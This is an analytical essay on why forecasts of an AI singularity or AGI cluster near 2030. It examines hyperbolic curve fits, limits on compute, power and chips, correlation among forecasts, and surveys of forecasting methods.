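Halving each generation time, as in the series 2 + 1 + ½ + …, meets the first condition, but shrinking the times as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on does not, because that series has no finite total. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found much the same boundary for computer speeds. Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time if the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth is 400 times as fast, but not if they are only 10 and 20 times as fast.

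Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits, but there is still no singularity. In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This meets both conditions, and A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, though by year 100 it has grown by only about 516.

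Judged by how soon each curve reaches a given level of AI, the one without a singularity date is far more explosive. A singularity date is therefore of little use for predicting when AI will reach that level, and the lack of one is no reassurance. Ord similarly argues that society would struggle to manage ten years of ordinary progress every year, even if growth never accelerated again.

### What a shortest round does to a fitted date

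Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some improvement loops can take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself. But those tools are only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains from rewriting them should soon run out unless the rest improves too. Designing a better main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades.

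Suppose each round of improvement doubles an AI system's capability, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what happens if rounds can keep getting shorter forever and if they can never take less than three months.

| Capability compared with the start | No shortest round | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 times | month 93 | month 93 |
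| 1 million times | month 105 | month 111 |
| 1 billion times | month 115 | month 141 |
| 1 trillion times | month 118 | month 171 |
| Infinite | month 120 | never |

The two histories are identical for the first 92 months. A forecaster who fitted the right curve to perfect data from those months would predict a singularity at month 120 in both cases and be wrong in one of them. More analysis wouldn't help, because the minimum has not yet affected the data. The date of the million-fold threshold differs by only about five months between the two histories, so a forecast of a nearby threshold can be roughly right despite a mistake that makes the singularity date meaningless.

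Doubling times can't substitute for generation times. If each round improves AI more than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round still takes a year. METR's falling doubling times therefore don't show whether the first of Ord's conditions is met. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning.

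A rising growth rate isn't enough to make a quantity reach infinity at a finite date either. If a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the quantity remains finite at every date. Whether a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the whole future course of its growth, including growth at levels that nobody has yet observed.

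Kendiukhov argues that data from the period when humans do the engineering can't show what will happen once the engineer starts to become more intelligent. The engineer's intelligence is fixed during that period, so any assumed link between intelligence and progress can match today's growth rate with a suitable constant. Kendiukhov suggests watching the handover from people to AI, which should be gradual enough to give some warning.

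In Ord's preferred scenario, growth starts at an exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a faster exponential rate, and eventually it levels off. A hyperbola would fit the period while AI is taking over the work well, but its singularity date would fall in a later phase that it doesn't describe.

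### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

Early evidence showed very small effects. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If software doubles in efficiency every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a 1% gain equals little more than a day of progress.

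By 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, but code is a poor measure of research. The company's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic said this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and the company thought the real increase was somewhat smaller.

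Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These figures are compatible, because with Davidson and Houlden's median values, four times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, and eight times as many by 1.9. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November assessment falls between the two.

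AI is also taking on more of the decisions in research. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

A score like this can't grow hyperbolically for long, and neither can the share of research that AI carries out, because both stop at 100%. If AI finished a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be a third faster, not a quarter. The share would rise during Ord's handover phase. What happens after that depends on the returns to research once AI does nearly all of it, and no company has reached that point.

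## Why do different extrapolations land near the same year?

Extrapolations give dates near 2030 for several unrelated reasons. Forecasters who use the same hyperbola get almost the same date even when they choose very different thresholds. Hyperbolas fitted to different series often reach infinity soon after the data end. Forecasters who don't use a hyperbola expect the supply of money, chips and power for AI to grow more slowly from about 2030, so they think transformative AI is most likely to arrive before then.

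### Different thresholds on one curve

The curve 100/(2030 − t) reaches 100 at the start of 2029, 1,000 about eleven months later and 10,000 about a month after that. Two forecasters who disagree a hundredfold about what transformative AI requires can therefore give dates less than a year apart. On an exponential curve, every factor of ten takes the same time, so their dates would be far apart.

The table compares four curves that all have a value of 20 in 2025 and are growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year at that moment.

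| Curve | Reaches 100 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 10,000 | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, β = 1 | 2029.0 | 2029.9 | 2029.99 | 2030 |
| Hyperbola, β = 2 | 2030.5 | 2033.6 | 2034.6 | 2035 |
| Hyperbola, β = 20 | 2032.7 | 2042.8 | 2051.7 | 2125 |
| Exponential | 2033.0 | 2044.6 | 2056.1 | none |

The dates cluster more tightly when β is small. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the time between crossing it and the singularity date by 10 if β is 1, by about 3 if β is 2, and by only 1.12 if β is 20. Davidson and Houlden's median estimates for self-improving AI software imply a β of 20. At that value, a disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date almost as much as it would under exponential growth.

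When the dates bunch together, the choice of threshold matters less, but the singularity date matters as much as before. If the true singularity date is 2035 instead of 2030, all three dates in the top row are five years too early. This kind of agreement shows that the forecasters used the same curve, which could still be wrong.

The agreement also comes from the part of the curve that is least likely to hold. Ord expects a hyperbola to stop fitting before its singularity date, for example because growth reaches a maximum rate. Suppose the quantity in the top row can't grow faster than a continuous 100% a year, which means doubling about every eight months. The curve reaches that limit at the start of 2029, when the quantity is 100, and continues as an exponential. The quantity then reaches 1,000 in spring 2031 and 10,000 in summer 2033, so the hundredfold disagreement moves the date by more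 than four and a half years instead of one.

### Singularity dates from different series

None of this explains why curves fitted to population and curves fitted to lists of milestones have similar singularity dates. Each series has its own curve, which could in principle reach infinity in any future year.

The forecasts also agree less closely than they first appear to. Turchin compares four predictions: 2026 from von Foerster, 2004 from Panov, 2040 from Schmidhuber, and a range of 2005 to 2030 from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Turchin puts their average between 2019 and 2025, and gets 2030 only after moving Panov's date to 2024, Schmidhuber's to 2036 and Vinge's to 2030, the end of Vinge's range. Only von Foerster and Panov got their dates by fitting a curve. Schmidhuber assumed 2040, and Vinge made a judgement. Korotayev's dates match most closely, at 2029 and 2027 for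 two milestone lists and 2027 for population.

#### Dates that follow the data

A hyperbola is infinite at its singularity date, so one fitted directly to finite measurements must reach infinity after the last data point. The ruler method can break this rule, as it did for Mount Etna. Anyone who fits a hyperbola directly to current figures in 2026 gets a date after 2026, whatever the figures measure. This rules out dates like 2010 for up-to-date fits but doesn't explain why they give 2030 instead of 2090.

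The time between the last data point and the forecast date depends on how fast the series is growing when the data end. On a hyperbola, this time is β divided by the growth rate at that point. The table shows this calculation for three series.

| Series | Time left if β = 1 | Time left if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| World population around 1960, growing 2% a year | 50 years | 150 years |
| World output in 2019, growing 3.7% a year | 28 years | 83 years |
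| AI time horizons, doubling every 7 months | 10 months | 30 months |

If β is between 1 and 3, extrapolating a series that doubles every seven months puts the singularity 10 to 30 months after the data end. A fit made in 2025 or 2026 will therefore almost always give a date before 2030. Milestone lists similarly give dates soon after the last event, because the singularity date is the date of that event plus a multiple of the last interval, and that interval is short on any list that includes the Internet.

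A hyperbola fitted to data with no singularity can still give a date soon after the last data point. For example, the values 5, 10, 20 and 40 for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 grow exponentially, but the best-fitting hyperbola with β = 1, fitted on a logarithmic scale, reaches infinity in late 2027. If the series keeps doubling every five years and a forecaster repeats the fit in 2035 with the latest four values, the date moves to late 2037. If growth were hyperbolic, new data would leave the date roughly unchanged.

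#### The same modern acceleration

Data on population, output and historical milestones all include the acceleration that began around 1800 and the rapid growth after 1945. The most recent data largely determine a singularity date, so these two periods can make several fits give similar dates even if the older data have nothing in common. Fits that exclude these periods give very different dates. For example, Yakovenko's curve for population before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130.

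On the curves fitted to Korotayev's two milestone lists, for example, the interval between one event and the next is about half the time from the earlier event to the singularity. Adding twice the interval to the earlier event's date therefore gives a rough date for the singularity. The table shows the result for lists that stop at three different points.

| Last event included | Modis's list | Panov's list | Difference |
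|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution (1775 or 1835) | 2089 | 2170 | 81 years |
| Mid-twentieth century (1950) | 2000 | 2065 | 65 years |
| The 1990s (1995 or 1991) | 2040 | 2032 | 8 years |

Single intervals are noisy, and a fit to a whole list would give steadier dates. But the two lists give similar dates only in the last row, where both use an interval that starts in 1950 and ends in the 1990s. Modis and Panov describe the 1950 milestone differently, but the fit uses only its date.

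The acceleration these series share really happened, but it doesn't imply a singularity. If the growth rate rose around the Industrial Revolution and again after the Second World War, then settled at a new level, every series that recorded those changes would bend upwards at the same times. A hyperbola fitted to any of them could still give a date in the twenty-first century.

#### One underlying process

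The agreement would be informative if all the series measured the same process. Suppose technology follows C/(t* − t) and population is proportional to the square of technology. Population then follows a hyperbola with β = 2 instead of β = 1, but has the same singularity date. Ord shows that the date stays the same more widely. For example, if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. A score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, does not go to infinity.

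Errors in estimates of ancient population have little to do with errors in dating stone tools, so if two series of this kind both gave 2027, the date would probably not be a result of bad data. The match would show where the curve was heading, but not that the process would keep following it until then. Korotayev believes that population and the milestones do record one process, but he expects it to slow down around the singularity date.

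The evidence for a single process is weak. In Kremer's model, output per person stays constant, so output and population should share a singularity date, but fits to output have given 2005 and 2047. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a common process before 1960. The years since are harder to explain with a single process, because population growth slowed while AI progress sped up. The feedback that drove population growth therefore cannot be what now drives AI.

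Of these causes, only a common process would make the matching dates evidence of a coming singularity, because the others would produce similar dates whether or not a singularity was coming.

### Why forecasts without a hyperbola also favour 2030

Many AI forecasters reach similar dates from the inputs to AI progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. Forecasters don't know how much effective compute is needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and that uncertainty is best measured in factors of ten. AI companies are multiplying their effective compute by ten much more often this decade than they can afterwards. This gives a reason to favour the current decade over any other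 for AGI's arrival, which Aschenbrenner had once thought arbitrary.

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade even at its best. Much of the current growth comes from gains that companies can make only once.

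- **Spending:** A million dollars used to be an outrageous amount to spend on a model. Aschenbrenner expected computing clusters worth $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which is close to the most that companies or even national economies could afford. After that, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy.
- **Chips:** Companies have moved from general-purpose processors to chips designed for AI and use less precise arithmetic. Once the chips are fully specialised, most of this gain is gone.
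- **Software:** Research becomes harder to speed up once most of the talented people who could do it already work on AI.

#### The most likely year and the median year

Suppose, for example, that AGI needs some number of orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI has at the end of 2026, and that every number up to some maximum is equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from 2027 to 2030, and by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year after that.

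| Range of possible requirements | Chance in each year to 2030 | Chance in each later year | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 factors of ten | 12.5% | 3.1% | end of 2030 |
| 12 factors of ten | 8.3% | 2.1% | end of 2038 |
| 24 factors of ten | 4.2% | 1.0% | end of 2062 |

The medians are up to 32 years apart, but in every row the most likely years are 2027 to 2030. Aschenbrenner similarly concludes that people can reasonably disagree about the median, but that the single most likely year should fall late in this decade.

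The conclusion depends on spreading the probability evenly. In this example, someone who is sure that AGI needs at least five more factors of ten would give it no chance before the end of 2034. The argument is also weaker if AGI depends on an idea that more computing power doesn't help people find.

#### Epoch AI's analysis of the limits

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI in August 2024, estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. GPT-4's training compute had exceeded GPT-2's by a similar factor. The paper considered four possible limits on this growth.

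| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 150,000 to 5 million times |

A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's is within or below all four ranges, so they concluded that growth could probably continue at the same pace until 2030. Power was likely to become the first limit, followed by chips.

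Sevilla and colleagues' power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run on trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Better hardware would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and a longer run by a factor of 3. With these combined savings of 24 times, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. They thought a single site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the largest runs might have to be spread across several sites.

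The analysis covered the period up to 2030, but it doesn't predict that growth will stop then. Sevilla and colleagues thought suppliers could add much more power if they planned three to five years ahead. A forecaster who cites the analysis as evidence of a slowdown in 2030 needs a further argument.

A figure in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, provides part of an explanation for the agreement. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while the total capacity of installed AI chips was growing by a factor of only 2.3. This was possible because a single run used only about 2.5% of the total. At those rates, though, the share almost doubles each year. It would reach a quarter of all capacity in early 2029 and all of it in early 2031. After that, training runs couldn't grow faster than the supply of chips, and competition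 between companies would cause them to reach this limit sooner.

Epoch AI expected growth in computing power, investment, data and energy to continue until 2030, but said this could not show when AI would match skilled humans at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how much more scaling that would take, or whether existing tests cover the tasks AI finds hardest.

#### Todd's version

Benjamin Todd gives a more recent version in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. Todd thinks that current growth can last until at least 2028, and that by about 2032 either progress will have slowed or AI will be contributing enough to research and revenue to keep it going.

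Chips are the most specific part of the case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already takes up around half of its most advanced capacity. One more doubling would use up the rest, and supply could then grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd estimates that even with ASML at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by 56% a year, which Todd rounds to 50%. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with about two at the current threefold growth a year.

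Electricity is another possible limit. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. The research workforce can't keep growing at its recent pace either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000. If growth in both computing power and researchers slowed sharply, Todd expects that progress that now takes two years would take five to seven.

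Money looks like less of a constraint now than it did to Aschenbrenner. The leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and has been more than tripling annually, a trend that would bring it to $10 trillion around 2030. With that much money at stake, companies might get around the other limits too. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. They might also fund more chip production, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years.

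Todd very roughly puts 40% on AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. Todd adds that these figures can easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so they support a concentration of probability around 2030 much better than any particular year.

#### Are the limits visible yet?

Total computing power is still growing much faster than Todd expects it to after 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, slightly faster than the 2.3-fold growth Epoch AI projected in 2025. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, which implies that companies got about 1.8 times as much agent work from each unit of computing power.

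One temporary source of growth has largely run out, however. Todd reports that reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so from here its compute can grow only about as fast as the total. The other limits are expected later, and we can't yet tell from 2026 data whether chip production or power will hold growth back in 2029.

The argument from inputs fits poorly with a hyperbolic forecast, even when both give 2030. A hyperbola requires growth to keep accelerating until the singularity date, but Aschenbrenner and Todd expect the growth of inputs to slow at about that time. Both can be right only if AI makes up for the slower inputs by improving itself or paying for its own expansion. Otherwise, the same limits that make 2030 a likely date in the input argument would keep growth from following the hyperbola.

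### Which explanation fits which forecasts?

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons with ever-shorter doublings can disagree about the threshold and still agree on the date, because the dates when the curve crosses different thresholds bunch together. On such a curve, Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds of 10 years and 1.5 months gave dates less than eight months apart. This bunching doesn't explain agreement between forecasters who assume a constant doubling time.

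Hyperbolas fitted directly to time horizons give dates in the mid to late 2020s because the data end in the mid-2020s and the series doubles within months. Milestone lists give 2027 and 2029 because their final intervals are short, their recent events are nearly identical, and their compilers tend to space milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale. People such as Aschenbrenner and Todd, who use no singularity date, also give special weight to the years around 2030 because of limits on inputs.

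The population forecast differs from the others in how far it extends past its data. Von Foerster's data ended in 1958, 68 years before his predicted date of 2026, while hyperbolas fitted to AI time horizons usually reach infinity within a few years of the last measurement. If modern AI had arrived twenty years later and developed in the same way, those fits would point to the 2040s, but von Foerster's date would still be 2026. Unless some process links population before 1960 to AI today, the dates agree by coincidence.

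## How much is the agreement worth as evidence?

The agreement on dates near 2030 is worth little more than a single forecast. The dates match closely only after adjustments, and forecasts that share data or assumptions tend to be wrong together. A different selection of published forecasts agrees even more closely on the late 2040s. Forecasters using several methods have moved their dates earlier since 2020. This shift is better evidence, but it mostly reflects how fast AI has improved.

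### Turchin's four forecasts

The claim that all hyperbolic projections converge around 2030 comes from Turchin, who compares four forecasts. The last column below shows how each forecaster arrived at the original date.

| Forecaster | Original date | Turchin's update | Basis of the original date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster (1960) | 2026 | none | curve fitted to population |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005–2030 | 2030 | judgement |
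| Panov (2003) | 2004 | 2024 | shrinking intervals between milestones |
| Schmidhuber (2006) | 2040 | 2036 | assumed in advance |
| Average | 2019–2025 | 2030 | |

Von Foerster's date has stayed the same, although population stopped following the curve in the 1960s. Turchin points out that the combined number of people and computers is still growing very quickly, but that is a different series and would need its own fit.

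Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and the update uses 2030, the last year of that range.

Panov's date moved by 20 years when Turchin replaced the last two events with more recent ones. The new calculation put further turning points in 2020 and 2023 and the singularity in mid-2024. Choosing a different recent event would have put the singularity in 2042. At the end of 2021, Turchin saw no sign of history speeding up significantly, apart from the Covid pandemic, and the mid-2024 date has since passed.

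For Schmidhuber, Turchin gives no calculation to explain the change from 2040 to 2036.

The original dates span 36 years and the updated ones span 12. If Vinge's range is replaced by its midpoint, the updates reduce the standard deviation from 15 years to 5. Turchin concludes that most hyperbolic predictions put the singularity at 2030, plus or minus 5 years. Without the updates, the margin would be plus or minus 15 years.

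### The best case for the claim

There are still good arguments for taking the match seriously. Von Foerster published his date in 1960, so later events and forecasters cannot have influenced it. Population estimates, fossils and stone tools have different sources of error, so a mistake in one should not carry over to the others. And Korotayev got 2027 by fitting a hyperbola to Panov's list without changing any of the events.

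Turchin's conclusion also relies less on the agreement than the claim suggests. Turchin estimates when dangerous AI could first arrive rather than when it will probably arrive, just as an engineer wants to know how soon a bridge might collapse rather than the average lifespan of such bridges. Turchin defines the earliest arrival as the date by which the chance reaches 10%, and puts it before 2030. A survey of AI researchers cited in the paper already implied a chance of about 15% by 2030, so the conclusion didn't depend on hyperbolas.

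The paper lists the survey results as one of several "partly independent" arguments for a date before 2030, but some of the others could have supported very different dates. In one, Turchin assumes that people alive today are observing AI research at a random point in its history. The research began in 1951, 67 years before 2018, so there is an even chance that AI will arrive within another 67 years, by 2085. He then allows for a recent tenfold growth in the number of researchers, which shortens the wait to about 7 years and moves the date to 2025. Because this argument can give either 2025 or 2085, its agreement with 2030 adds little evidence. In another argument, Turchin extrapolates the size of neural networks to 100 trillion connections, the low end of estimates for the human brain. One trend reached that size around 2024, and another would reach it in the mid-2030s.

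### How correlation shrinks the evidence

Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, but only the errors they don't share. Suppose n forecasts each have a typical error of σ years. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average (its typical error squared) is σ²/n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance is

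σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts, m, whose average would be equally accurate. Setting σ²/m equal to the expression above gives

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation ρ | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
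| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so collecting more forecasts of the same kind soon stops helping.

Shared errors also make forecasts look more precise than they are. Suppose five forecasters all assume that growth will stay hyperbolic, and that this assumption typically throws the date off by 12 years. Each forecaster's own data add a separate error of 6 years. The shared error accounts for 144/(144 + 36) of the variance, so ρ is 0.8. The dates differ from one another only because of the separate errors, so they typically lie about 6 years from their average. A reader who thought the forecasts were independent would put the error of that average at 6/√5, or 2.7 years, when it is actually 12.3 years.

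A single set of dates isn't enough to estimate ρ, because forecasts could agree closely if they were all accurate or if they all shared an error. It has to be judged from how the forecasters worked. Von Foerster and Panov both extrapolated an acceleration to the point where it becomes infinite, and Turchin describes Schmidhuber's milestones as similar to Panov's. Vinge's range is the most independent of the four, but it was a guess spanning 25 years. The four rows probably count as one or two independent forecasts.

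### Would the dates agree without a singularity?

Agreement supports a real transition near 2030 only if it is more likely with such a transition than without one. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that the transition is real. They give agreement this close an 80% chance if the transition is real and a 60% chance if the dates come from the methods. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a real transition and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the methods. Their confidence should rise to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%.

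The agreement looks far more impressive when compared with random dates, but no critic claims that the dates are random. If each date could fall anywhere in 500 years, the chance of three landing within five years of a fourth would be about 1 in 125,000, and the same person's confidence would rise to more than 99.9%. In practice, hyperbolas fitted to recent data usually reach infinity soon after the data end, and people who compile milestones tend to space them more closely towards their own time. Dates in the first half of this century are therefore likely whether or not the forecasts are right.

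The 60% in the example is a guess. Someone who thinks the methods would produce such agreement only 20% of the time should end up 50% confident. Critics and defenders of the claim disagree mainly about how likely the methods are to produce such agreement, and more matching dates don't help settle that.

Korotayev attributes much of the match between his dates of 2027 and 2029 to coincidence, and a rough calculation supports him. The date from Modis's list has a standard error of about 17 years. If the date from Panov's list is equally uncertain, the two dates would fall within two years of each other only about 7% of the time, even if both lists recorded the same process. So the close match was lucky whether or not a singularity is coming.

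### Which dates get counted?

Turchin's table omits several singularity dates calculated from long-run history. Korotayev reports that in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko calculated a date of 1981 and interpreted the years since then as a slowdown. Henry Adams got 1921 and 2025, fits to economic output gave 2005 and 2047, and Johansen and Sornette got 2052. Of these six, only 2025 is within five years of 2030.

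Nobody knows how many other fits people made and never published. Suppose a researcher tries ten combinations of data and method, and each is equally likely to give any year from 2000 to 2100. The chance that at least one lands within five years of 2030 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the researcher publishes only that one, it will look like independent confirmation.

Forecasters can also match their results to dates they already know. Korotayev describes his date of 2029 as identical to Kurzweil's most recent one, but according to a footnote, Kurzweil's date was for human immortality. Kurzweil's date for the singularity was 2045, which Korotayev also considers not very different from 2029. There are so many well-known predictions, for so many different events, that almost any result will be close to one of them.

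In 2017 Akop Nazaretyan, who studies history on the scale of the whole universe, also wrote that researchers extrapolating the hyperbola had reached a "nearly unanimous" result, but he put it around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev checked the work of the researchers Nazaretyan had in mind and found that one had never calculated a singularity date, Kurzweil had not formally extrapolated the curve, and Panov had got 2004. Panov's list has thus served as evidence for convergence around both 2030 and 2050.

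### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Schmidhuber raised this doubt about his own date of 2040. The journalist Kevin Kelly named the idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, partly after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year its author would turn 70. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* repeats Kelly's account that the years matched in every case, but notes that the data were not kept.

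Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For 55 of them, the database had enough information to estimate how long the author would live. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the author's expected death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it, about nine would have fallen within that range by chance.

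AI Impacts tested the idea another way on a later version of the data. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, older people would expect a much shorter wait. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

These results concern human-level AI, and forecasts of the singularity could differ. AI Impacts suggests that wishful thinking would matter more for events that might save people from death, such as the singularity or moving minds into computers. Kelly also looked for singularity predictions, but the search was small and showed only that many people expected the singularity within their lifetimes.

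#### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another habit, predicting that AI is 16 to 25 years away. More than a third of the 95 predictions did this. They also reported that experts and non-experts followed the same pattern, but according to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, they sorted people into the two groups incorrectly. The overall share doesn't depend on that sorting.

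Anyone who followed this habit in 2010 would have named a year between 2026 and 2035. The habit can therefore produce dates near 2030 without anyone fitting a curve, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median predicted date of 2030. But Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, saw no sign of convergence in the same predictions. Even excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years.

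People who publish predictions may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, though the groups were small and hard to match. A likely reason is that people with exciting views are more willing to announce them. The dates in a collection of published predictions, like Turchin's, could then be too early even if every forecaster was sincere.

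### RAND's argument from a shared shift

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a better argument from agreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They look at whether forecasts have moved in the same direction rather than whether they give the same year. The report defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. The forecasts it reviews use various definitions, but it mainly compares each method with that method's own earlier results.

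| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines better than people at every task | 2060 (survey in 2022) | 2047 (survey in 2023) |
| AI researchers: all jobs fully automated | 2164 (survey in 2022) | 2116 (survey in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform: AGI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Models based on computing power | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (in 2025) |

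Sarma and colleagues conclude that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", though they warn that all the methods have serious limitations.

The habit of putting AI about twenty years away can't explain a shift this large. On Metaculus, the expected wait fell from 50 years to 7 in about six years. If forecasters had kept the wait at twenty years, the predicted date would have moved one year later every year.

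But the methods are not very independent. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly after major model releases. The forecasting models based on computing power moved largely because companies were using more of it and using it more efficiently, which also improved the new AI systems. The report adds that these forecasting models shape expectations across research, industry and government, so they may have influenced people who answer surveys or forecast on Metaculus. If the correlation between the three methods is 0.5, they provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent methods.

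The report also treats investment as an indirect forecast. Large technology companies were planning to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. The report acknowledges that this evidence is partly circular, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions. They may also be spending because they fear falling behind a competitor.

The shared cause of the shift, faster AI progress than people expected, is itself evidence. But a forecaster who has already taken this progress into account shouldn't count the shift as additional evidence. The agreement mainly shows that the move to earlier dates was not a quirk of one method. It doesn't point to a particular year, since the latest dates in the table range from about 2030 to 2116.

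### Forecasts that disagree

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all jobs, both well after 2030. Sarma and colleagues also describe wide disagreement about whether today's methods are enough. People who expect AGI to come mainly from more computing power give dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, while those who think today's methods will hit fundamental limits give the 2050s or later.

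Part of the gap comes from differences in the question asked, since the two medians are 69 years apart even though they came from the same survey. Someone could consistently expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 and the automation of every job to take decades longer.

The survey's date of 2047 is also close to three others, but the only reason to group the four is that they agree. Kurzweil's date for the singularity was 2045, Roodman's model of world output gave 2047, and Johansen and Sornette gave 2052. The four dates average 2048, with a standard deviation of 3 years, compared with 5 for Turchin's updated dates, and they come from more varied methods. However, they refer to different events, and the two forecasts of 2047 match by coincidence.

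#### How earlier forecasts have done

Past progress gives some reason to distrust the later dates. Cotra's 2020 model, based on computing power, put the median arrival of transformative AI around 2050, but according to Sarma and colleagues, AI has advanced faster than the model assumed. AI systems have also come close to the maximum score within months on many tests meant to challenge them for years. On MMLU, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve.

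By contrast, the LessWrong user jessicata found that most predictions about AI in 2025 expected too much. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but the best model got about 37%. jessicata acknowledged a selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Bold public predictions can therefore be too early even when progress is faster than more cautious forecasts expected.

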